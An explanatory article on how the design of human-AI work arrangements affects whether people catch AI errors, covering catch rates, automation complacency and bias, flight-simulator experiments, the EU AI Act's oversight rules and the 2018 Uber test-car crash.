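# How the design of human-AI teams at work affects whether people catch AI errors

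## What replacement and augmentation mean, and how error catching is measured

In a human-AI team, people and an artificial intelligence (AI) system contribute to the same piece of work. Such teams read medical scans, sort job applications, answer customers and write software. AI systems make mistakes in all of these jobs, and organisations usually rely on their staff to notice the mistakes before they do harm. Whether staff succeed depends partly on their skill and care, and partly on how managers and engineers have organised the work: who does the task first, who checks it, what the checker can see, and who is responsible for the result. Researchers studied such choices long before modern AI, notably in sociotechnical systems research, which began in British coal mines around 1950 and treats work as a joint product of technology and social organisation.

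Most ways of dividing work between people and AI are of two types. In a replacement-style design, the AI does the task, and people either leave the work or stay on to monitor the AI, approve its output or handle exceptions. In an augmentation-style design, a person still does the task, and the AI supplies advice, parts of the work or a second opinion.

### One job, three arrangements

In a hypothetical invoice approval job, someone decides whether a company should pay each bill from its suppliers. The evidence is the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's bank details on file.

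The company could let the AI decide alone. The software compares each bill with the order and pays those that match, and a clerk sees only the rest. Or the AI could draft and a person approve. The software again compares them and proposes "pay" or "hold", but no money leaves until a clerk approves the payment. Or a person could decide and the AI comment. The clerk compares the bill with the order and enters a decision, then the software points out any concerns, such as a bank account that differs from the one the supplier used last year, and the clerk can reconsider.

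Only the last of these arrangements is augmentation-style. Companies often describe AI drafting as assistance because a human approves every payment, but the clerk who approves drafts no longer does the matching and instead checks the AI's conclusion for signs of error. The same software could be used in all three arrangements, so a product's name doesn't show which one a company has adopted.

Most workplaces combine replacement and augmentation, because a job contains many tasks. The invoice office might let the AI pay small bills alone, draft decisions on medium-sized ones and leave the largest to a clerk. A typical hiring system also combines them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes one, based on work with a bank. The software extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, scores how well each applicant fits the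 post, and ranks the applicants into a shortlist. Human resources staff then make the final decision, with the AI as an adviser. In the earlier screening, the AI does the task and recruiters review what it produces. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist may well notice a poor candidate on it, but cannot notice a good one whom the software ranked too low to appear.

### Catch rates, false overrides and a worked example

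Error catching means noticing that an AI output is wrong and correcting it before it takes effect. The catch rate is the share of AI errors that the people in the workflow catch. People can also reject an AI output that was correct, which is called a false override.

Researchers sort the errors that people miss into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a clerk pays a bill twice because the software did not flag the duplicate. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, as when a clerk pays a forged bill because the software marked it as genuine, even though its bank details do not match those on file.

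Automation complacency and automation bias are two further reasons people miss errors. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely, typically after it has worked reliably, as when a clerk doesn't open a file the software has processed. Automation bias is giving a system's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants, as when a clerk sees that the file contradicts the software but believes the software anyway. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both, which earlier researchers had mostly studied separately. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. When a decision aid is imperfect, automation bias leads to both omission errors (missing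 problems the aid doesn't flag) and commission errors (following its incorrect advice).

An organisation can miss all of this if it tracks only the accuracy of its final decisions. Suppose the invoice software drafts 1,000 decisions a month and gets 50 wrong. In January the clerk is wary and rejects many drafts, some needlessly. By June the clerk has come to rely on the software. Assume every caught error leads to the right decision and every false override to a wrong one.

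| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI errors | 50 | 50 |
| AI errors the clerk catches | 40 | 20 |
| False overrides | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong final decisions | 10 + 20 = 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |

The catch rate has halved, and three times as many AI errors now get through. But accuracy has not changed, and in both months the team is more accurate than the software alone, which is right 95% of the time, so a manager has no obvious cause for alarm. If the missed errors are payments to fraudsters, and the false overrides in January only delayed payments to some honest suppliers by a day, the company is much worse off.

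In general, if an AI makes *E* errors in *N* outputs, the number of wrong final decisions is *E*(1 − *c*) + (*N* − *E*)*f*, where *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that people reject). When the AI errs on 5% of outputs, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a one-point fall in the false override rate cancels the effect of a 19-point fall in the catch rate on overall accuracy. As AI errors become rarer, the catch rate affects overall accuracy less relative to the false override rate, which makes overall accuracy a worse measure of error catching.

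To calculate the catch rate, the company has to know which drafts were wrong, including the ones nobody noticed. Counting the drafts the clerk rejected isn't enough, because a fall from 60 in January to 20 in June could mean either that the clerk is catching fewer errors or that the software is making fewer. The company can either have other people redo a random sample of the work without seeing the AI's answer, or plant known errors and count how many the clerk finds.

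### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A clerk who was good at matching bills might become worse at spotting bad ones after the matching is automated. The classic explanation comes from factories and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who wrote mainly about process plants, explained how automating a process can worsen the problems of its human operators.

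Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. She called the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks". It usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator who adjusts a process by hand brings it smoothly to its new level with few movements. A beginner overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth around the target. After a long spell of watching a machine do the work, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and because they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated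 plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Losing the ability to do a task unaided, after doing it with a machine or leaving it to one, is usually called deskilling.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. A takeover also usually means that something has gone wrong, so the operator has to take unusual actions and should be more skilled and less busy than average.

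Monitoring is also hard because attention fades. Drawing on experiments on sustained attention, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve the problem, since they can copy down readings without taking them in.

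The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check them. The operator cannot redo the calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should decide which ones to accept. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". More reliable automation also gives operators fewer chances to practise, so the best systems may need the most spending on training.

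Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to office work with AI. Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and was writing about processes that can run out of control in seconds or minutes. A clerk can spend ten minutes on a suspicious bill and has a purchase order to compare it with, so "impossible" is too strong for invoices. Bainbridge accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. The points about practice and attention apply better to office work, because they depend on how rarely a person does the work and how rarely anything goes wrong. Psychologists later tested the point about attention in flight simulators.

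The paper also describes drawbacks of augmentation. Bainbridge observed that people who follow a computer's advice respond more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. In one study Bainbridge cited, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload. In another, manual control worked better when there was one thing to control, but an autopilot helped in a busier cockpit simulator.

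Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems fail in obvious ways. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Planting errors to measure catch rates could have the same effect, and companies that do this would do well to tell staff.

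### What checking is like as a job

More recent research treats oversight as a job that can be well or badly designed. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops in which four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, and found this both ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about more selective approaches, such as learning where the AI was weak and looking there for points it had wrongly awarded, or concentrating on borderline cases. These are reports of what people experienced, and a method that feels better may not catch more errors. The time limit was realistic enough, though, since an employer that adopts AI to save labour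 will rarely pay someone to redo all the work.

Faas and colleagues also set out four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sterz and others. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. Employers can grant the power to intervene by adding a button, but motivation is harder to supply, as Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) found in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a three-month field study of eight university tutors. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. They disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. For most of the term it changed nothing, because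 the lecturer wanted to judge its quality first and used it only once to update the assistant.

The researchers then added two features to the tutors' screens. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a tool for sharing with fellow tutors gave them a sense of company. But the tutors still doubted whether their interventions mattered. The researchers concluded that this problem came from how the oversight was arranged and that no interface could fix it. A study of eight tutors on one course is too small to establish a general rule, but the mechanism is plausible. People who never see the effect of their corrections have little reason to keep looking for errors and cannot learn which corrections were right.

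### Why organisations keep a person in place

Faas and colleagues give practical, ethical and legal reasons for keeping a human checker despite these problems. A person can step in when the AI fails, be held to account, and preserve human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. Bainbridge had also argued in 1983 that automating some parts of a process costs more than it is worth, and that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them.

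The best-known legal reason is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software, tools for managing workers, exam scoring and some credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Paying suppliers does not appear there. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

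- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act itself calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could seriously harm someone.

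As of December 2026, none of these duties applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists individually, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

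Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, has a more basic objection to such rules. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assume people can do the overseeing, though the evidence suggests that people often cannot. Green argues that such policies do harm themselves by lending legitimacy to faulty software and letting agencies and vendors shift blame onto the human overseer. Green wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt it.

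Green's objection stands, at least until regulators or standards bodies ask for evidence of what overseers catch. Article 14 does name automation bias, and it requires overseers to have suitable tools, an understanding of the system and real power to reject its output. But awareness of the bias is a weak remedy if even experts are prone to it and simple practice does not help, as Parasuraman and Manzey found for complacency. Article 14 also does not set a catch rate or require anyone to measure one. A company could satisfy its wording with the June clerk, who knows about automation bias and has an override button but misses 30 of 50 errors.

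### Five questions about any design

The evidence so far suggests five questions for judging whether a design gives people a fair chance of catching AI errors.

1. **Who makes the first judgement?** A clerk who has already reached a decision can compare it with the AI's. A clerk who starts from the AI's draft may have no separate view to compare. Faas and colleagues stress that assessing a system requires judgement at least partly independent of it, and that a person who approves every output as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all.

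2. **What does the checker see, and when?** The checker may have the original evidence or only the AI's summary of it, and may see it before the money moves or a month later. Timing matters in physical processes too. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can compensate for a developing fault, so that the operator sees no trend until the fault is beyond control.

3. **How often does the AI err?** Frequent errors keep people alert but burden them with corrections. Rare errors are harder to watch for, and they make catch rates unreliable: with only five errors in 1,000 outputs, a single extra catch moves the rate by 20 points.

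4. **Who answers for the result?** People need to know which parts of the work are theirs. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge warned that operators who do not know which tasks the computer is handling run into the same trouble as human teams with no clear division of responsibility. A person may also carry the blame for outcomes that the design gave them no real means to change.

5. **Does the checker still practise the task?** A clerk who matches some bills by hand every week keeps the knowledge that a good check requires. One who has only ever approved drafts may never have had it, and a high catch rate in the first year after a company adopts AI may owe a good deal to what its staff learned before.

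## Flight simulator experiments on people who monitor automation

Bainbridge's point about fading attention applied to people who only watch a display, but pilots and plant operators usually have other work to do while they watch. In the early 1990s the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, who later co-wrote the 2010 review of complacency and automation bias, used a flight simulator to test how people monitor automation while doing other tasks.

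### Watching as one of three jobs

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand to follow a target and managed the fuel. They also monitored an automatic system that detected malfunctions, because it sometimes missed one. This monitoring task was a small example of a replacement-style design.

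The researchers varied the system's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Some of the constant systems had low reliability, so consistent reliability, as well as high reliability, seems to affect how well people catch failures.

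When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was or whether its reliability changed. They missed failures when they also had to attend to steering and fuel. Half an hour of watching did not by itself make them poor monitors, though Bainbridge's argument might suggest it would. By the same logic, a clerk who approves payment drafts between phone calls is less able to catch errors than one who does nothing else for half an hour.

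A later experiment, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), also found that people were worse at detecting failures when the workload was high. Its 96 participants monitored automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, while the researchers tracked their eyes. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss gives no signal to draw a person's eye to the right place. The same is true in an office, where staff will look at a good bill that the software has flagged by mistake but have no particular reason to open a forged one that it has passed.

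### The same events with and without an aid

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick whether people would have missed the same events without any automation. Their study, published in 1999, gave half of 80 students an automated aid and left the other half with only their instruments. According to Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into a red zone. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds and then reset.

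The aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The students still had to respond to each event themselves, so this was an augmentation-style design. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave wrong instructions another six times.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). These misses were omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors by following about 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

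The aid nevertheless improved the students' overall scores. The table shows the average numbers of correct responses given in Skitka's report, except for the last row, which was calculated by subtraction.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| The 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The 12 events the aid got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |

The students with the aid had a catch rate of 47%, but their final accuracy was still five points higher than that of students without it, because the aid was usually right and helped them with events they would otherwise have missed. Measuring only final accuracy would have hidden how many of the aid's errors they missed. If people kept behaving the same way, the advantage would disappear once the aid got about 20% of events wrong.

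### Professional pilots and second crew members

Trained pilots made mistakes similar to those of students flying for course credit, who have little at stake. Aviation Today described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

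Mosier, Skitka and Heers also studied pilots of highly automated aircraft, and found that they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for employers that rely on staff to report whether they checked, because a person can sincerely recall a confirmation that never appeared. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That pattern emerged from a later analysis, and it may be that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

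*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether a second person helps catch an automated aid's errors, using 48 students who worked alone and 48 pairs. Pairs did no better than individuals at noticing events the aid failed to announce or at rejecting its wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

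However, the two members of each pair did not work independently. They watched the same screen and shared responsibility for it, only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, and the "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The result is therefore weak evidence against the EU's requirement of two separate confirmations for a biometric match. It does count against a common, less demanding arrangement in which a colleague looks over the first person's shoulder while doing something else.

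### Attention, trust and the right amount of checking

Researchers disagree about why people miss these failures. One explanation is that people have limited attention and give it to the steering, which goes visibly wrong within seconds if neglected, while the automated task usually runs correctly on its own. This fits the finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do, but it fits Skitka's results less well. If the aid had let students move their attention to the joystick, they should have steered better than students without it, but the difference was not significant.

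Skitka's students relied on the aid even though, on average, they underrated it. It announced 94% of events, and their average estimate was about 81%. This counts against the simplest form of another explanation, misplaced trust, in which people rely on a system because they think it is better than it is. Skitka gave Aviation Today several other reasons: people avoid mental effort, try less hard when they share a task with a "team member", and defer to a computer as an authority. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility did make more errors of both kinds. But they answered after the flights, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than what caused it.

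The third explanation is that infrequent checking can be sensible. Someone with several instruments cannot watch them all constantly, and should look less at those that rarely need attention. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people who check a reliable system infrequently are complacent only if they check it less often than the best possible strategy requires. Even someone who follows that strategy will miss some failures. Suppose a gauge shows a fault for ten seconds, and a person who is also steering has time to glance at it only once every 20 seconds. That person will miss half the faults while doing the job as well as anyone could. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, also quotes their objection that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

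The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* kept the term "complacency" but made attention central to explaining it. The review describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention, and says that bias affects teams as well as individuals. This explanation removes much of the blame from the person monitoring, because a conscientious person with too many tasks can still miss a failure. Showing that someone checks too little still requires a standard for how much checking is enough.

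*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model of optimal monitoring for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as the complacency account predicts, but that their efficiency improved over time. Complacency should get worse as a system builds a good record, so the model's developers concluded that it did not explain the poor monitoring.

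In the 2019 eye-tracking experiment, participants divided their attention roughly equally among the three displays and detected failures about as well on the 95% reliable display as on the 70% reliable one. This result is also hard to reconcile with a simple account based on trust, because people who looked less at displays they trusted more would have neglected the most reliable one.

Moray and Inagaki are right that a low catch rate alone does not show that the checker is at fault. Training or supervision might help a clerk who checks less than the job allows. But if the clerk already checks as much as the workload permits and still misses errors, the employer has to reduce the workload or change the design.

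### Handing the task back, and showing people failures

Giving people the task back from time to time improves their monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Participants again steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engine readings. In the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions, the researchers handed the engine task back to participants for ten minutes. One group got the task back regardless of performance, while in another it depended on how well each person had been monitoring. Both methods improved monitoring.

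This is close to Bainbridge's advice that operators should run the plant by hand for part of every shift. An invoice office could copy it by turning off the drafts for an hour a week. The experiment covered only 90 minutes of work, so how long the benefit would last is unknown.

Seeing automation fail may also help people catch its errors. In the 1993 experiment, people whose automation regularly had periods of lower reliability stayed better at detecting its mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start were less inclined to follow it later. They also note that such people may become too reluctant to use it, which would mean more false overrides. People who practice with a system that works mainly learn that it works, which may be why simple practice does not eliminate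 complacency. Trainers could instead use recorded cases in which the real system failed.

Training people to catch an aid's errors has had mixed results. In the experiment with pairs, Skitka and colleagues also compared three kinds of training. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably improve their performance, and adding the word "Verify" to each message on the screen had no effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors. People who have learned about commission errors can check an instruction when it appears, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid gives no message.

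### Warnings about AI error in 2026

Vicente and Matute tested warnings with a simulated AI. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture. The AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 pictures. Ten recommendations were wrong, all on pictures with the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer on pictures with that mix while the AI was on.

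| Participants | What they heard about the AI | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 175 students | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 198 people online | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| | Nothing about mistakes | 30% |
| 243 people online | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
| | Nothing about mistakes | 35% |
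| | The same warning, but no AI help | 4% |

In the experiment with students, stating the error rate worked better than saying nothing, though the difference was clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. The "80% correct" group did not differ reliably from either of the other groups. The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment, but when the researchers repeated it with new participants, the warning made no reliable difference while the AI was on, and both groups with AI did far worse than people working alone. Warnings are easy to give, and in the student experiment they did not make people worse at the pictures the AI got right. But they are a weak defence, since warned participants in the last experiment caught 68% of the AI's errors on a task that unassisted people got 96% right.

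The researchers then switched the AI off and showed everyone 25 more pictures. In the last experiment, people who had worked with the AI without being warned still got 24% of the same kind of picture wrong, apparently because they had learned the AI's mistake. People who had never had its help got 6% wrong. Warned participants got 15% wrong, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups.

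Competition between tasks does not easily explain these results, because participants had only one task and the evidence was on the screen beside the recommendation. In the last experiment, more than 80% of those who worked with the AI said they had noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, when the true rate was 17%. Like Skitka's students, they did not overestimate the system's reliability, but knowing how often it failed did not tell them which outputs to reject, and they still followed it when it was wrong.

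This also suggests that monitoring automation and taking its advice go wrong for partly different reasons. Giving people who monitor automation less other work should help them catch failures that nobody flags. It may do little for people who see the AI's answer before forming their own view, for whom the order of those two steps matters more. According to the 2010 review, training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The newer results are compatible with that if "prevent" means eliminate rather than reduce.

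### From simulators to offices

The percentages in these experiments should not be used to predict what office staff will catch. Most participants were students or people recruited online, their sessions lasted from about 13 minutes to two hours, and the tasks took only a few minutes to learn. Skitka's students also had gauges that they knew to be correct. A recruiter judging a CV, or a lawyer reading an AI summary of a contract, often has no equivalent, which makes errors harder to recognise. But office workers usually know their field and can take longer than ten seconds. A clerk who overlooks a suspicious bill can still find it later if the payment has not gone out.

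The comparisons between designs are more useful than the percentages. Having other tasks to do made people worse at monitoring in both 1993 and 2019, and there is no obvious reason why answering email would interfere less than steering with a joystick. The tendency to follow wrong advice appeared in students, in pilots and, decades later, in people using a simulated AI for a task that didn't involve flying. It is therefore likely to affect office workers too, though how strongly will depend on their expertise and on the consequences they would face for a mistake.

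Failures were also much more common in the experiments than they are in many jobs. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in little more than an hour, so students were often reminded that it could fail. Someone who supervises a more reliable system may go weeks without seeing it fail. A two-hour session cannot reproduce the months of routine that can precede a serious failure, such as the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018.

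## Uber's test cars and the change from two operators to one

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to catch its errors. She was alone because Uber had stopped putting a second operator in its test cars about five months earlier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

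### The job before and after the change

Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe and employed 254 "vehicle operators" to ride in them. The cars drove themselves along mapped routes while the operators watched for mistakes, which makes this a replacement-style design. According to the agency's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, the job originally had two positions. The "pilot" in the driver's seat watched everything the car did and took over if it ran a red light, drifted out of its lane or did anything else unsafe. The "co-pilot" in the passenger seat looked for abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped navigate, kept in touch with the base and noted unusual events on a laptop.

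In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. A tablet on the dashboard replaced the laptop and let the operator log an event with one or two touches. Uber told investigators that the tablet made logging simple enough for one person, and that using single operators allowed it to run more cars. It made the change despite some employees' safety concerns, according to Fortune (2018), which cited the New York Times.

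Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, trained as both pilot and co-pilot, and switched to working alone on 25 October. Her regular shift ran from 4 pm to 2:30 am, Friday to Monday, with one 30-minute break and two 10-minute breaks. Uber required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and log anything unusual. The route that night was an 11.2-mile loop. She had completed it 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

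The change halved the number of people watching the road. It also gave the remaining operator a reason to look away, if only briefly, and removed the only colleague who could see whether she was watching.

### The last six seconds

Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. The table combines the car's data with the video of her gaze.

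| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", and between predicting no movement and movement along the next lane | |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | |
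| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, registers an emergency and holds back braking | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going because it discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified her, it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators did expect this, because the company trained them to look out for jaywalkers and they encountered jaywalkers routinely.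 Watching for jaywalkers was the kind of leftover task that Bainbridge had described.

Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second before braking in an emergency, which Uber defined as any situation that needed braking harder or more abruptly than set limits. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over. Uber added it because false alarms might have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the second had passed, the software would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

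The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Vasquez was there to prevent omission errors, but the design relied on her during that second without giving her any sign that something was wrong. By the time the alert sounded, she had already looked up.

Vasquez did respond when the system prompted her earlier in the drive. About 19 minutes before the crash, it announced that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But an alert at the start of the delay would probably not have saved Herzberg either, because only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. To prevent the crash, someone had to notice the error before the software did. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin a response that avoided the collision.

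### Why the factory brakes were off

The car was a Volvo XC90 with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them.

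Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, even if the driver did nothing. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so it somewhat overstates the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested a standard XC90 with a moving dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

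The factory system provided a second check that was not subject to boredom. Uber had a reason to switch it off, but did not replace all of its functions, and then removed the second operator as well. That left Vasquez as the only protection against errors the software failed to recognise.

### What the Board concluded

The NTSB named as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also listed contributing factors:

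- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective supervision of operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which the Board put down to a poor safety culture;
- Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs;
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

The evidence reflects badly on Uber's supervision of its operators. Every car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the company's ban on phones, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a performance bonus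 for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

The Board also criticised the removal of the second operator, who could have spotted hazards and reminded the first of her responsibilities. One crash is not enough to prove that a second operator would have prevented it. A second operator typing on a laptop might have missed Herzberg too, and student pairs in a flight simulator caught no more errors than individuals did. But even a second operator who missed Herzberg could have helped, because Vasquez would probably not have streamed a show for 39 minutes beside a colleague whose job was to report what went wrong in the car.

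### The operator's fault or a moral crumple zone

The case against Vasquez is strong. Uber had covered the phone ban in her training, and posters near the drivers' lounge repeated it. Streetlights lit the road, nothing blocked her view, and the brakes worked. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed she had not.

Fading attention does not explain Vasquez's behaviour well either. Her account began streaming at 9:16 pm, a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not drift over a long watch. She also chose her competing task, whereas those in the simulator experiments on complacency were part of the job. Months of uneventful laps may have made her choice feel safe, as Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement, but one operator's case cannot show how much the laps contributed.

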